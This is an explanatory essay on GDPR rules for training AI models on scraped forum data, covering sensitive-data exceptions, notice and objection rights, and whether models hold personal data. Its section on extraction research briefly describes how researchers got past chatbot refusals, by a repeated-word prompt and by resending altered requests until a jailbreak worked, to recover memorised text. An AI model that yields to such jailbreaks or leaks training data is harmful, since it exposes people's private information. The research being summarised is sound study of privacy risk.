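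Anna may not have manifestly made the information about her operation public, even though she posted it herself on a forum that anyone can read. The forum has no privacy settings, and if it never told her that outsiders could read her posts, it did not meet the court's condition. A developer would reply that the court was discussing form entries and "Like" buttons, whose audience is less obvious than a forum's. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted in 2025 that users who share sensitive data in a public profile or comment have manifestly made it public.

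Even if Anna made the information public, it is unsettled whether anyone may then reuse it for any purpose. E+H, an Austrian law firm, sees significant uncertainty about whether the exception also covers passing the data on to third parties, and leans towards a narrow reading. The CJEU's October 2024 judgment in a case that the privacy activist Maximilian Schrems brought against Meta also suggests a narrow reading. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* describes the court's interpretation of the exception as restrictive. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and the court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation.

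The exception does not cover the data about Piotr, because the CJEU held that it applies only to data about the person who made the data public. Tomasz's intentions and the number of people in Kraków who already know are irrelevant. A developer relying on this exception for a whole crawl would have to establish, sentence by sentence, who is writing and about whom. For example, "My wife has diabetes", posted under a man's full name, is health data about an identifiable woman who may never have visited the forum.

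Article 9 also allows processing that is necessary for scientific research, a term that, under a recital of the GDPR, should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. But the exception requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate to the aim and protects the people concerned. A company cannot create that basis by labelling its work as research. It must also be pursuing research, and Privacy World assumes that commercial model training does not serve that purpose. A university that builds a model to study language has a much better case, depending on its national law.

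The exception for substantial public interest also applies only if a law provides for it. The others cover situations such as employment, medical care and legal claims, which are unrelated to a general crawl. The company has no exception it can rely on for Tomasz's sentence about Piotr.

### The rule for search engines

Search engine operators faced the same problem years before chatbot developers did. They copy and index pages without knowing what is on them, and many of those pages describe people's illnesses, beliefs or affairs. In *GC and Others* the CJEU had to decide whether Article 9 applied to these operators.

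Four people asked Google to remove links from search results for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage about a political aide's alleged relationship with a mayor, and another to an article that named a former spokesman of the Church of Scientology. The third person had come under investigation over the funding of a political party, and a court had later discharged him. The fourth had received a seven-year sentence for sexual assaults on children. Google refused, and the French regulator, the CNIL, closed their complaints. France's highest administrative court then referred the cases to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

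The CJEU rejected Google's argument for an exemption (text in IPPT). The prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to every controller and every kind of processing, but a search engine's role can affect the extent of its duties. The search engine is responsible for displaying the link in the results for a person's name, and the court did not hold it responsible for the sensitive data on someone else's page. The prohibition therefore applies to it "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities", through a check that the operator makes when the person asks. In principle the operator must then remove the link, unless the person manifestly made the information public or the link is strictly necessary to protect the public's freedom of information.

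In practice, a search engine can index a page about somebody's illness and do nothing about it until that person complains. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) pointed out that nobody had said which exception Google was relying on in the meantime. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to anyone else who relies on the ruling.

### How the EDPB applies it to training data

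The EDPB borrowed it in July 2026. It accepts in its draft that a developer will probably collect some special category data whatever precautions it takes, and it considers that *GC and Others* can be relevant to such "incidental and residual" collection. By this it means processing that the developer does not intend but that still happens to some extent despite measures to prevent it. It adds that the ruling is no general exemption and that each developer must check four conditions:

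1. The processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
2. Any processing of special category data is incidental and residual, and none of it is intentional.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether the data includes special categories, and so to prevent their collection.
4. The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the dissemination of such data.

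The first condition is the vaguest, because the EDPB does not explain which similarities are relevant. The second excludes a company that crawls a patients' forum to build a medical chatbot.

Under the fourth condition, the chatbot company must take measures before the crawl. It must define precise criteria, apply filters against special categories, and leave out sites that structurally contain sensitive data, such as a forum for people with multiple sclerosis. It could still include the cycling forum. After collection, the company must delete any special category data as soon as it identifies it. Software might detect a diagnosis next to a full name and remove Tomasz's sentence. If it does not, Piotr can ask for deletion, and the company must comply if his request plausibly indicates that the data is about his health.

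During development, the company must make the model resist extraction, test it against state-of-the-art privacy attacks, and add output filters to the finished system. Once people are using the chatbot, the company must monitor its outputs constantly. If the chatbot mentions Piotr's illness anyway, the company must act immediately, for instance by strengthening the filter or restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, the EDPB wants developers to consider machine unlearning, which means techniques for removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. The company must be able to prove that the conditions hold and that its measures work.

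Law firms describe the result differently. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* emphasises that residual processing is not necessarily unlawful without an Article 9 exception. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* emphasises that the prohibition also covers incidental processing, though it adds that a developer may be able to justify it. Slaughter and May's reading is closer to the operative paragraph, in which the EDPB applies the prohibition only within the framework of the developer's powers and capabilities. But a developer that fails any of the conditions is subject to the full prohibition, so Alston & Bird's warning is the safer basis for planning.

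Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system* reports that the CNIL, citing the same ruling, had already stated in June 2025 that residual and unintended collection is not unlawful in itself. The CNIL required developers to delete the data once they became aware of it. The later draft adds the comparison with search engines as an express condition, along with detailed duties concerning the model itself.

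The position on criminal records is less clear. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the processing of data about convictions and offences. *GC and Others* also covered this data, including reports of proceedings that ended without a conviction, which are common on local news sites. The EDPB mentions Article 10 when it describes the ruling, but the conditions and measures the EDPB sets out refer only to special categories of data.

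### Can a filter stand in for delisting?

Privacy World objects that the court gave search engines flexibility for a reason that does not apply to AI models. A search engine can always undo the harm to an individual by removing a result on request, and anyone can check the removal, but the developer of a trained model can only filter its outputs. Privacy World concludes that the EDPB has borrowed the flexibility "without the feature that justified it".

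The EDPB concedes the technical premise, since it states in the same draft that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. But delisting is a more modest remedy than the objection suggests. It removes a link from the results for a person's name, while the page stays online and can still appear in searches for other words. The court's concern in 2019 was that anyone could type a name and get a profile of the person. Delisting addresses that harm by suppressing an output, much as a filter does when it stops a chatbot from discussing Piotr's health.

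The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking, because Piotr can search for his own name and see that the link has gone, but he cannot try every question in every language that might get the chatbot to mention his illness. The comparison fails altogether for downloadable models, whose users can remove the filter. The developer chose to give up control of such a model, which weakens any argument that its "powers and capabilities" end once the model is on other people's computers. For these models, the objection seems right, and only removing the data before training gives people like Piotr real protection.

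The objection is weaker for a chatbot that stays on its developer's servers, because the EDPB demands more of developers than the court demanded of Google. Google could wait for a complaint, while a developer has to filter, delete and test without one. This extra work partly makes up for the weak remedy afterwards. The objection is stronger against the Cologne court's view that, for data about third parties, the prohibition applies only once the person concerned makes a request. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court itself was not entirely sure of this view.

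Even with filtering, a chatbot company also differs from a search engine because it copies a page to use its contents. A search engine directs people to the page, which supports the public's freedom of information, and the court weighed that in its favour. In December 2025 the CJEU was strict with another business that handles large amounts of other people's content. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a case record from the EU's fundamental rights agency, the operator of an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another exception.

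A marketplace can hold back an advertisement and ask the advertiser for proof, but a crawler can do neither with a forum post. The court also framed the duty in terms of "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which leaves some room for honest mistakes. Still, the ruling is hard to reconcile with a rule that would let a controller wait for a complaint before acting. It gives some support to the EDPB's insistence on filtering first, though the EDPB does not discuss the ruling in the Article 9 part of its draft.

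The EDPB also does not explain there how its approach fits with the passage on mixed datasets, and the two are hard to reconcile. Under the EDPB's third condition, the company benefits from being unable to tell which pages contain sensitive data. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the inability to separate sensitive items from the rest extended the prohibition to the whole set. A court that followed the EDPB would let the company keep its crawl, delete Tomasz's sentence and filter the chatbot's answers. A court that applied the 2023 passage literally could treat the collection of the whole dataset as unlawful, and the EDPB's guidelines would not bind it. The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would reduce that risk by adding an exception for AI to Article 9.

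## Notice, objection and opt-out before training

Legitimate interest lets a company scrape Piotr Nowak's data from a cycling forum without asking him. The GDPR still requires the company to tell him about it (Article 14) and allows him to object (Article 21). Both rights are most useful between the crawl and the training run.

### Telling people the company cannot reach

Article 14 applies when a controller gets personal data from somewhere other than the data subject. The controller must tell the data subject who it is, what it wants the data for, which legal basis it relies on, what kinds of data it holds, where it got them and what rights the data subject has. It must do this within a reasonable period, and no later than one month after obtaining the data.

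A company that has crawled millions of pages cannot write to everyone whose data they contain. Article 14(5)(b) excuses it from informing people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns in its draft guidelines on scraping that companies should not rely on this exception routinely unless they process data for archiving, research or statistics. To use the exception, a company must weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. It does this for the whole dataset, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the company's safeguards.

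In one EDPB example, a developer collects social media pages and forum discussions going back 20 years. It excludes pages that directly identify people, the data contain no direct identifiers, and a public notice is enough. In another, a developer collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and must inform each of them. The cycling forum fits neither example. Anna Kowalska posted under her full name, so the company could not rely on the first example. It would probably still qualify for the exception to individual notice, because her name does not give it an address to write to.

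Regulators are stricter with a controller that knows whom to contact. Rijo (2026), in *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI*, reports on a June 2024 opinion about an AI system trained on 3,000 student aid files. Denmark's regulator wanted the people concerned, who had applied for a disability supplement, to be notified by letter or digital mail.

A company that is exempt from notifying people individually must publish the information instead. The EDPB expects it to identify its sources precisely and describe the crawler. If a complete list of sources would take too much effort, the company should list as many as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why. The EDPB considers it good practice to make the scraped web addresses searchable and to give the dates of collection. A developer that obtained a ready-made dataset should also tell people how to contact whoever scraped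 it.

A searchable list would help Anna, who remembers posting on the forum, provided she has heard of the company. It would not help Piotr, who does not know that Tomasz wrote about his multiple sclerosis there and so would not recognise the forum's name as relevant to him.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recently dealt with a similar problem by other means. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, concerns AI agents that users connect to their email or messaging accounts. People who write to those users probably don't know that an agent can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data from such accounts, but the DPC obtained commitments that they will not. Keeping data out of training is the only protection that works for people who cannot know that they should object.

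### What Article 21 gives, and what an opt-out adds

Anyone whose data a company processes on the basis of legitimate interest can object at any time, "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop, unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, rights and freedoms, or needs the data for legal claims. While the company considers the objection, the person can ask it under Article 18 to restrict the processing, which should keep the data out of any training run that starts during that time. If the objection succeeds, the person can have the data deleted under Article 17.

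An objection is harder for the company to answer than the general balancing test because the company must show a compelling reason to keep one person's data, not just defend the crawl as a whole. It would struggle to show this for a sentence about Piotr's illness, since no chatbot depends on it. The company might reply that its compelling interest is in training on a very large body of text, which it cannot search again for every objector. But Article 21, unlike Article 14, has no exception for disproportionate effort.

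The requirement to give grounds is the weak point for the objector. Piotr's illness gives him strong grounds, and Anna might say that she has not told her employer about her operation. Someone who simply dislikes AI companies describes an opinion more than a situation, and a company could turn that person down. The rule for direct marketing is more generous. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that people have an absolute right to object to it, even to something as harmless as a letter in the post.

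An unconditional opt-out, which the EDPB's 2024 opinion lists as a mitigating measure, would bring AI training close to that rule. The opinion also suggests that developers run an opt-out list, where people give details that identify them on particular websites so that the developer does not collect their data there. A footnote lets the developer refuse on the same compelling grounds as under Article 21, so this opt-out would be conditional. The 2026 draft mentions the list without the footnote, and it is unclear whether the EDPB has changed its position.

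Article 21 also allows people to object by automated means. *The European Union general data protection regulation* links this to Do Not Track, a browser setting that tells websites the user does not want to be tracked. Anna's browser would send this signal to the sites she visits but not to the chatbot company, whose crawler fetches her post from the forum's server.

### Waiting before training

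The EDPB's opinion suggests a wait between collection and training but sets no length for it, because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The company would finish a crawl, publish the list of sites, collect objections, remove the data concerned and only then start training.

The wait closes a gap in Article 14, which gives a company up to a month to inform people. A company could start training two weeks after a crawl and still publish its notice on time, but too late for anyone to act on it before training began. Developers may answer that they crawl continuously and that old data would make their models outdated. They could hold back each batch of new pages instead of the whole dataset, though the model would then be a few months behind.

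The EDPB did not repeat the suggestion in its 2026 draft, which refers instead to objections before collection. With these, the company never holds the data, but people have to anticipate the crawl. If they can object afterwards, they can at least look up which sites it covered.

Meta gave its own users a period of this kind before training was due to begin on 27 May 2025. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) describes the notices it began sending in April, in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. Ísland.is, in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence*, advised Icelanders to object before the end of May, since their posts might otherwise enter training data permanently.

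### Piotr Nowak asks to be left out

Suppose a friend tells Piotr about the forum thread, and he writes to the chatbot company before it trains its model, asking to be left out.

Nowak is the most common surname in Poland, and Piotr is a common first name. A search of the dataset for "Piotr Nowak" returns thousands of passages about other men, including a former international footballer. It also misses passages about the right man, because Polish names change their endings ("to Piotr Nowak" is "Piotrowi Nowakowi") and because his clubmates call him Piotrek without using his surname.

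If the company has already replaced names with placeholders, a search for an objector's data may find nothing. OpenAI's *Consumer Privacy* describes a related practice, removing personal identifiers from training sets wherever possible. Removing identifiers protects people in general but makes it harder to act on an individual's objection.

The company could delete every passage containing the name, which would remove a lot of text about other people who never asked for that, or it could ask Piotr for more details. The GDPR does not oblige a company to gather extra information just to identify someone. A company that cannot identify a person is also exempt from most data subject rights (Articles 15 to 20) until the person supplies the missing information. The right to object is not among them, but Article 12 lets the company refuse an objection if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the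 person. So Piotr sends his town, his club and the address of the thread, which gives the company more information about him than its crawler collected.

Another forum may also have quoted Tomasz's post, and an archive may have saved the whole thread. Deduplication software catches nearly identical pages, but it can easily miss one quoted sentence in a new discussion. To exclude Piotr's data properly, the company has to search for the information about his illness as well as the address he sent. His right covers data concerning him, whoever wrote it. Tomasz loses little, because his post stays on the forum. An opt-out list that asks people to identify themselves on a website works much better for Anna, who has an account there, than for Piotr, who does not.

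If the company obtained the thread in a ready-made dataset, the firm that scraped it is usually a separate controller, and Piotr has to object to that firm too. If that firm deletes the data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

A month later the crawler returns to the forum, where the thread is still online. It will copy Tomasz's sentence again unless the company has recorded Piotr's objection and checks new pages against it. The company therefore needs to store Piotr's details in order to avoid processing them, which is a small and probably justified intrusion. A record of only the thread's address would miss new pages about him, while a record of only his name would also match pages about the footballer. The company must also remove his data from its stored datasets, because developers reuse them. Anthropic's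 *Model training notice* states that Anthropic may reuse the same training material for newer versions of its models.

Each developer manages its own opt-out list under the EDPB's suggestion, so Piotr would have to repeat the process with the next developer.

### What the developers offer

Large developers' request procedures match Article 21 less closely than their privacy notices suggest. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how anyone, including people without an account, can ask the company to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. Applicants must send links to chats that contain the information and explain why it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as the person's role in public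 life. These criteria resemble those the CJEU set for removing search results in *Google Spain* (2014). The procedure suits complaints about what a chatbot has already written, but it gives Piotr no way to keep a forum thread out of a training set.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges the right to object and promises to stop processing unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It says it will answer within a month, or up to three for complex requests. But it does not link personal data in its training material to individuals, and it warns that this limits its ability to find a person's information there. It asks for details such as the prompt that produced the information, but a person can supply a prompt only once a model exists.

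Meta treats objections from its users differently from those of other people. According to the Hamburg Data Protection Authority's public Q&A, *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Facebook and Instagram users need not give reasons, and their objection takes effect once Meta confirms it. The objection covers only future training, and Meta may still use posts and photos of them on other people's accounts unless the account's owner has also objected. The authority also wrote that users could not object to training on their conversations with Meta's chatbot, although a later copy of Meta's objection form does cover those conversations.

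For data from outside its platforms, Meta has a separate form that requires more information and supporting documents. Gizmodo described an earlier version on which people could ask to see, correct or delete their data. Redact's *Facebook AI opt out guide*, published by a company that sells data-deletion software, quotes Meta as saying it no longer offers these options because it does not store such data in a way that shows whose it is. That leaves only the option to object. Google (2026) says in its privacy information for the Gemini apps that it uses users' data to improve its models, depending on their settings. Those settings do not help someone whom others have written about on a forum.

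| Developer | Who can use the procedure | What they must supply | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone | Links to chats, detailed reasons, proof of identity | Keeps the information out of ChatGPT's responses |
| Anthropic | Anyone | Name, email address, and details such as prompts, screenshots or web addresses | A case-by-case review, with limited ability to find a person in the training data |
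| Meta, users' own posts | Facebook and Instagram users | A form, with reasons optional | Keeps their public posts out of future training |
| Meta, data from elsewhere | Anyone | A form with more detail and supporting documents | An objection, but no access, correction or deletion |
| Google, Gemini apps | Gemini users | A choice in their settings | Affects the use of their own Gemini data |

Objecting is easiest for a company's own users. LinkedIn members can object with a switch in their account settings, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*.

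### How many people know, and how many object

The best figures on awareness come from noyb (2025), a critic of Meta, which commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Of those surveyed, 27% had not heard of Meta's plan to train AI on their data, though noyb also writes in the same release that "almost two thirds" had heard of it, which would leave more than a third unaware. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among respondents aged 16 to 30, 21% recalled Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI.

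noyb was campaigning against the training, and it extrapolated from Germany to all of Meta's users in the EU, which the survey cannot support. People also forget notices that they did receive. Meta had sent more than two billion notifications and emails from May 2024, during its first attempt, according to Data Phoenix's *Meta expressed its disappointment at having to pause training*. Even so, the survey describes favourable conditions: a company that could contact its users directly, and a plan that the press covered widely. Awareness of a scraper that can do neither is almost certainly lower.

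noyb reports neither how many respondents knew that they could object nor how many had done so. OpenAI and Anthropic give no numbers on the pages that explain their procedures. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* mentions a report that Meta had to compile by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working, and a count of objections would belong there. Such a count would need careful reading, since a low number could mean that people do not mind or that they never found the form. With only 7% in favour, indifference and ignorance are both likelier explanations for silence than approval.

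## Whether a trained model still holds personal data

Suppose the chatbot company trained its model on the cycling forum without a valid legal basis. The legal consequences depend on whether the finished model still holds information about Anna Kowalska and Piotr Nowak. If it does, then storing the model, selling it and answering questions with it can all count as processing personal data, and each company that does any of these needs its own legal basis. Piotr could also demand that his data be erased from the model as well as from the dataset. If the model holds nothing about anyone, the GDPR does not apply to it. A regulator could still fine the company for the training, but the company could probably keep selling the product.

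### Hamburg's view: only fragments

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a large language model stores no personal data, the position most favourable to developers.

The authority's argument starts from tokens, the short chunks into which software splits text before a model can use it. In its example, a German sentence meaning "Mia Müller has lied", the model receives the name as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", each converted to a number. Training adjusts the parameters so that "ller" is likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts, and "he" in others, where the word is "Mühe" (effort). On this account, the model ends up with probabilities about the German language, none of which refers to a woman called Mia Müller. The authority contrasted this with things the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses,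 exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or something that person owns. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar result in October 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

If a trained model holds no personal data, three consequences follow. Storing the model is not processing personal data. People can exercise their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model inside it. And if a developer trained the model unlawfully, a company that later uses it does not break data protection law merely by doing so.

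The argument about fragments would apply equally to a text file, whose characters mean nothing individually and whose information lies in their order. If a model reliably completes a true sentence about Mia Müller, it is hard to see why it should matter that the sentence exists as probabilities. The authority anticipated a version of this objection and replied that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key can restore the whole training set. That is true, but a data subject is affected if even one sentence about them can be recovered.

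The authority's better argument was about effort. Under CJEU case law, a way of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The authority wrote that extracting training data takes expertise, and that checking the result takes access to the training data, which developers rarely publish. Breaking through a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. This argument depends on what people can realistically extract from a model, which is an empirical question, rather than on what the model stores.

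### The EDPB's test

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every data subject: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and any extra information those people could get.

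Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice, or one built to answer questions about people in its training data. Regulators should expect to evaluate other models thoroughly, looking at the developer's sources, filtering, training method and tests against known attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to that attack. A model that anyone can download needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only employees can use. If the developer's documents do not support its claim of anonymity, the regulator can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB (2025) secretariat said in webinar slides that the GDPR does not apply to an anonymised model, "but the bar is high".

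The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between Hamburg's and the EDPB's. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether a model holds personal data depends on whether the users of a given application are likely to enter a prompt that identifies someone. On this approach, the model inside an invoice-sorting tool would not count as holding personal data, even if it could describe Piotr's illness. That would not settle the question under the EDPB's test, which also covers direct access to the model, for instance after a leak.

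VISCHER also gives the example of a chatbot that is asked who heads the Swiss data protection authority. The chatbot supplies the name without any attack, although the prompt didn't contain it. The EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data from a model to be insignificant for every data subject, so a general-purpose model that can name public officials it learned about in training cannot be anonymous. Anna and Piotr are in a different position, because nobody knows whether a model would output their data.

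### Anonymous for one company, personal for another

In September 2025 the CJEU decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case that developers can cite in their favour. It arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the commenters that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, found a breach. The General Court annulled that decision, but the CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back to it (EUR-Lex, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

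The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope* (2025) explains that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The comments that the SRB shared with Deloitte were still personal data for the SRB, which could link them to the people who wrote them. According to the judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, they might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither lift the safeguards nor identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking. The SRB still had to tell the writers about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the data.

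Applied to models, the ruling could mean that the same model holds personal data for its developer but is anonymous for a customer. A developer that has kept its crawl can compare an output about Piotr with the forum thread, while an accountancy firm that runs a copy of the model on its own server has no crawl to check. The model would still not be anonymous for the firm if it produced Piotr's full name next to his diagnosis, because no safeguard would then hide who he is.

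The ruling helps much less with models released for download. The CJEU held that when a holder passes on data that is not personal in its own hands to someone with reasonable means of identifying the person, the data becomes personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the sender. A developer that publishes a model passes it to everyone, including Piotr's neighbours, who may be able to identify him.

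### What the 2026 guidelines add

The EDPB published its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in draft on 7 July 2026, together with its scraping guidelines. The anonymisation guidelines take the SRB ruling into account, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), an announcement by Malta's regulator, the IDPC. The consultation closed on 30 October, the date given in Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

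The guidelines address AI models only briefly. In one passage, the EDPB mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models and refers readers to its 2024 opinion. In another, it treats models, like synthetic data, as data that represents correlations in the original information, and warns that a prompt containing additional information can elicit something new about a particular person. The EDPB gives no worked example of a model and no numerical threshold, so a developer has to apply the general test.

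That test has three criteria. The data must not contain a unique combination of attributes relating to one person, nobody must be able to link it to other data about the same person, and nobody must be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. Models do not usually contain separate records, so the last criterion matters most for them. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests and depends on the data being tested rather than on general knowledge alone. For example, the statement "Green is a popular colour" lets someone guess that a man called Connor likes green, but it is not data about Connor.

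The EDPB offers a way to check this by comparison. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person's records, and A the process that turns a dataset into the supposedly anonymous result. If somebody can infer a fact about the person equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference does not come from that person's data, but if they can infer it only from A(D), the result relates to that person. For a chatbot, D is the crawl and A is the training run. The company would train one model with Tomasz's post about Piotr's multiple sclerosis and another without it, then check whether the illness can be inferred only from the first. No developer will train a large model twice for each person in a crawl, though it could run the comparison on smaller models. The guidelines also accept other evidence, such as tracing how the inference came about.

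The EDPB does not regard it as effective identification when somebody infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation, gets one of them right, and cannot tell which. This could help developers, because a chatbot that mixes true statements about private individuals with invented ones might leave its users in the same position, unless they can check the answer elsewhere, as Piotr's friends can.

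Other passages in the guidelines undermine Hamburg's argument about effort. The EDPB advises against relying on an attacker's lack of motive, and it does not treat a contractual ban, such as a clause in a model's terms of use, as a legal prohibition. Even a legal prohibition carries little weight if there is evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification easier. Data that was once anonymous can become personal again as techniques improve, so a developer's finding of anonymity may not remain valid.

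### What researchers have got out of models

In an extraction attack, a researcher tries to make a model reproduce its training data, usually by giving it the beginning of a text to continue. Membership inference tests only whether a particular text was in the training set. The researcher measures how well the model predicts the text and compares the result with that of models that never saw it. Learning only that Anna's post was in the training data would reveal little about her, but learning the same about a post on a forum for people with multiple sclerosis would reveal a lot about its author.

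In the best-known attack on a commercial chatbot, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which eventually made it produce other text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. The queries cost around $200, but Hamburg's data protection authority objected that this figure left out the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

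More recent studies have concentrated on books, which are easier to check. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

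For p to reach one half, the model must give each correct token a probability of almost 99% on average, which is very unlikely unless it has memorised the passage. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. The researchers found that most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books.

Those models were open for anyone to download. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems with their developers' safeguards in place. They asked each model to continue the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, then kept asking for more. If a model refused, they tried a jailbreak, sending many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table gives the share of the book they recovered nearly word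 for word.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

These results contradict Hamburg's view that extraction is rare and requires elaborate attacks, at least for famous texts. They are much weaker evidence about Anna. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the web, and models memorise repeated text far more readily than text that appears once in their training data. Her post is closer to *Sandman Slim*, and is probably repeated much less than that book. People whose details recur across news archives, court reports and copied threads face a higher risk, even if they are not famous.

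Membership inference works less well on large models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters, which involved training many comparison models. In practical settings the attack scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outsider without the computing power to train comparison models would normally do worse.

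The evidence suggests that a large model holds a great deal about some people and nothing recoverable about most. The EDPB's draft treats a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data as entirely personal data, unless its holder handles the parts separately. Nobody can yet reliably separate a model's parameters this way. Memorised data about one person could therefore bring the entire model under the GDPR, although an erasure request from Anna could still achieve nothing if the model holds nothing about her.

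### Song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on memorisation under copyright law in a case that GEMA, Germany's music rights society, brought against OpenAI (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o (Conventus Law, *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*). The court held that the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in the chatbot's answers were both reproductions under copyright law. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not these reproductions.

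PwC's *LG München* explains that the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out chance because the texts were long and complex. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. The law firm CMS reports that the court considered it enough that the model could render the lyrics recognisably.

Hamburg drew the opposite conclusion from the same technical fact. The court's ruling does not bind data protection regulators, and copyright law does not depend on whether a person is identifiable. Its reasoning would also be harder to apply to Piotr, because a chatbot could produce a five-word statement that he has multiple sclerosis by guessing, but not a whole song. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German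 copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* expected the appeal to depend on whether memorisation is reproduction.

### If the training was unlawful

The EDPB's 2024 opinion sets out three scenarios for a model built on unlawfully processed data.

In one scenario, a company trains a model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and the same company then uses the model, for example to run a chatbot. The EDPB leaves regulators to decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the regulator should count the earlier breach against it in the balancing step, because people may not expect the company to use data it should never have had. If the regulator orders the company to delete the data, the company cannot go on processing it in the chatbot.

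In another scenario, a company such as a bank buys the model from the chatbot company and becomes a controller too. The bank must then check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. It should ask where the data came from, whether it originated in a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check must be more thorough if the bank's use poses greater risks to the people in the training data. A developer's declaration under the AI Act that a high-risk system complies with data protection law is relevant but not conclusive. Filters that the bank cannot switch off count in its favour. In Hamburg's view, the bank would have none of these duties, because the developer alone is responsible for unlawful training.

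In the remaining scenario, the developer trains unlawfully but anonymises the model before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect that use. Personal data that users type into the chatbot needs its own legal basis.

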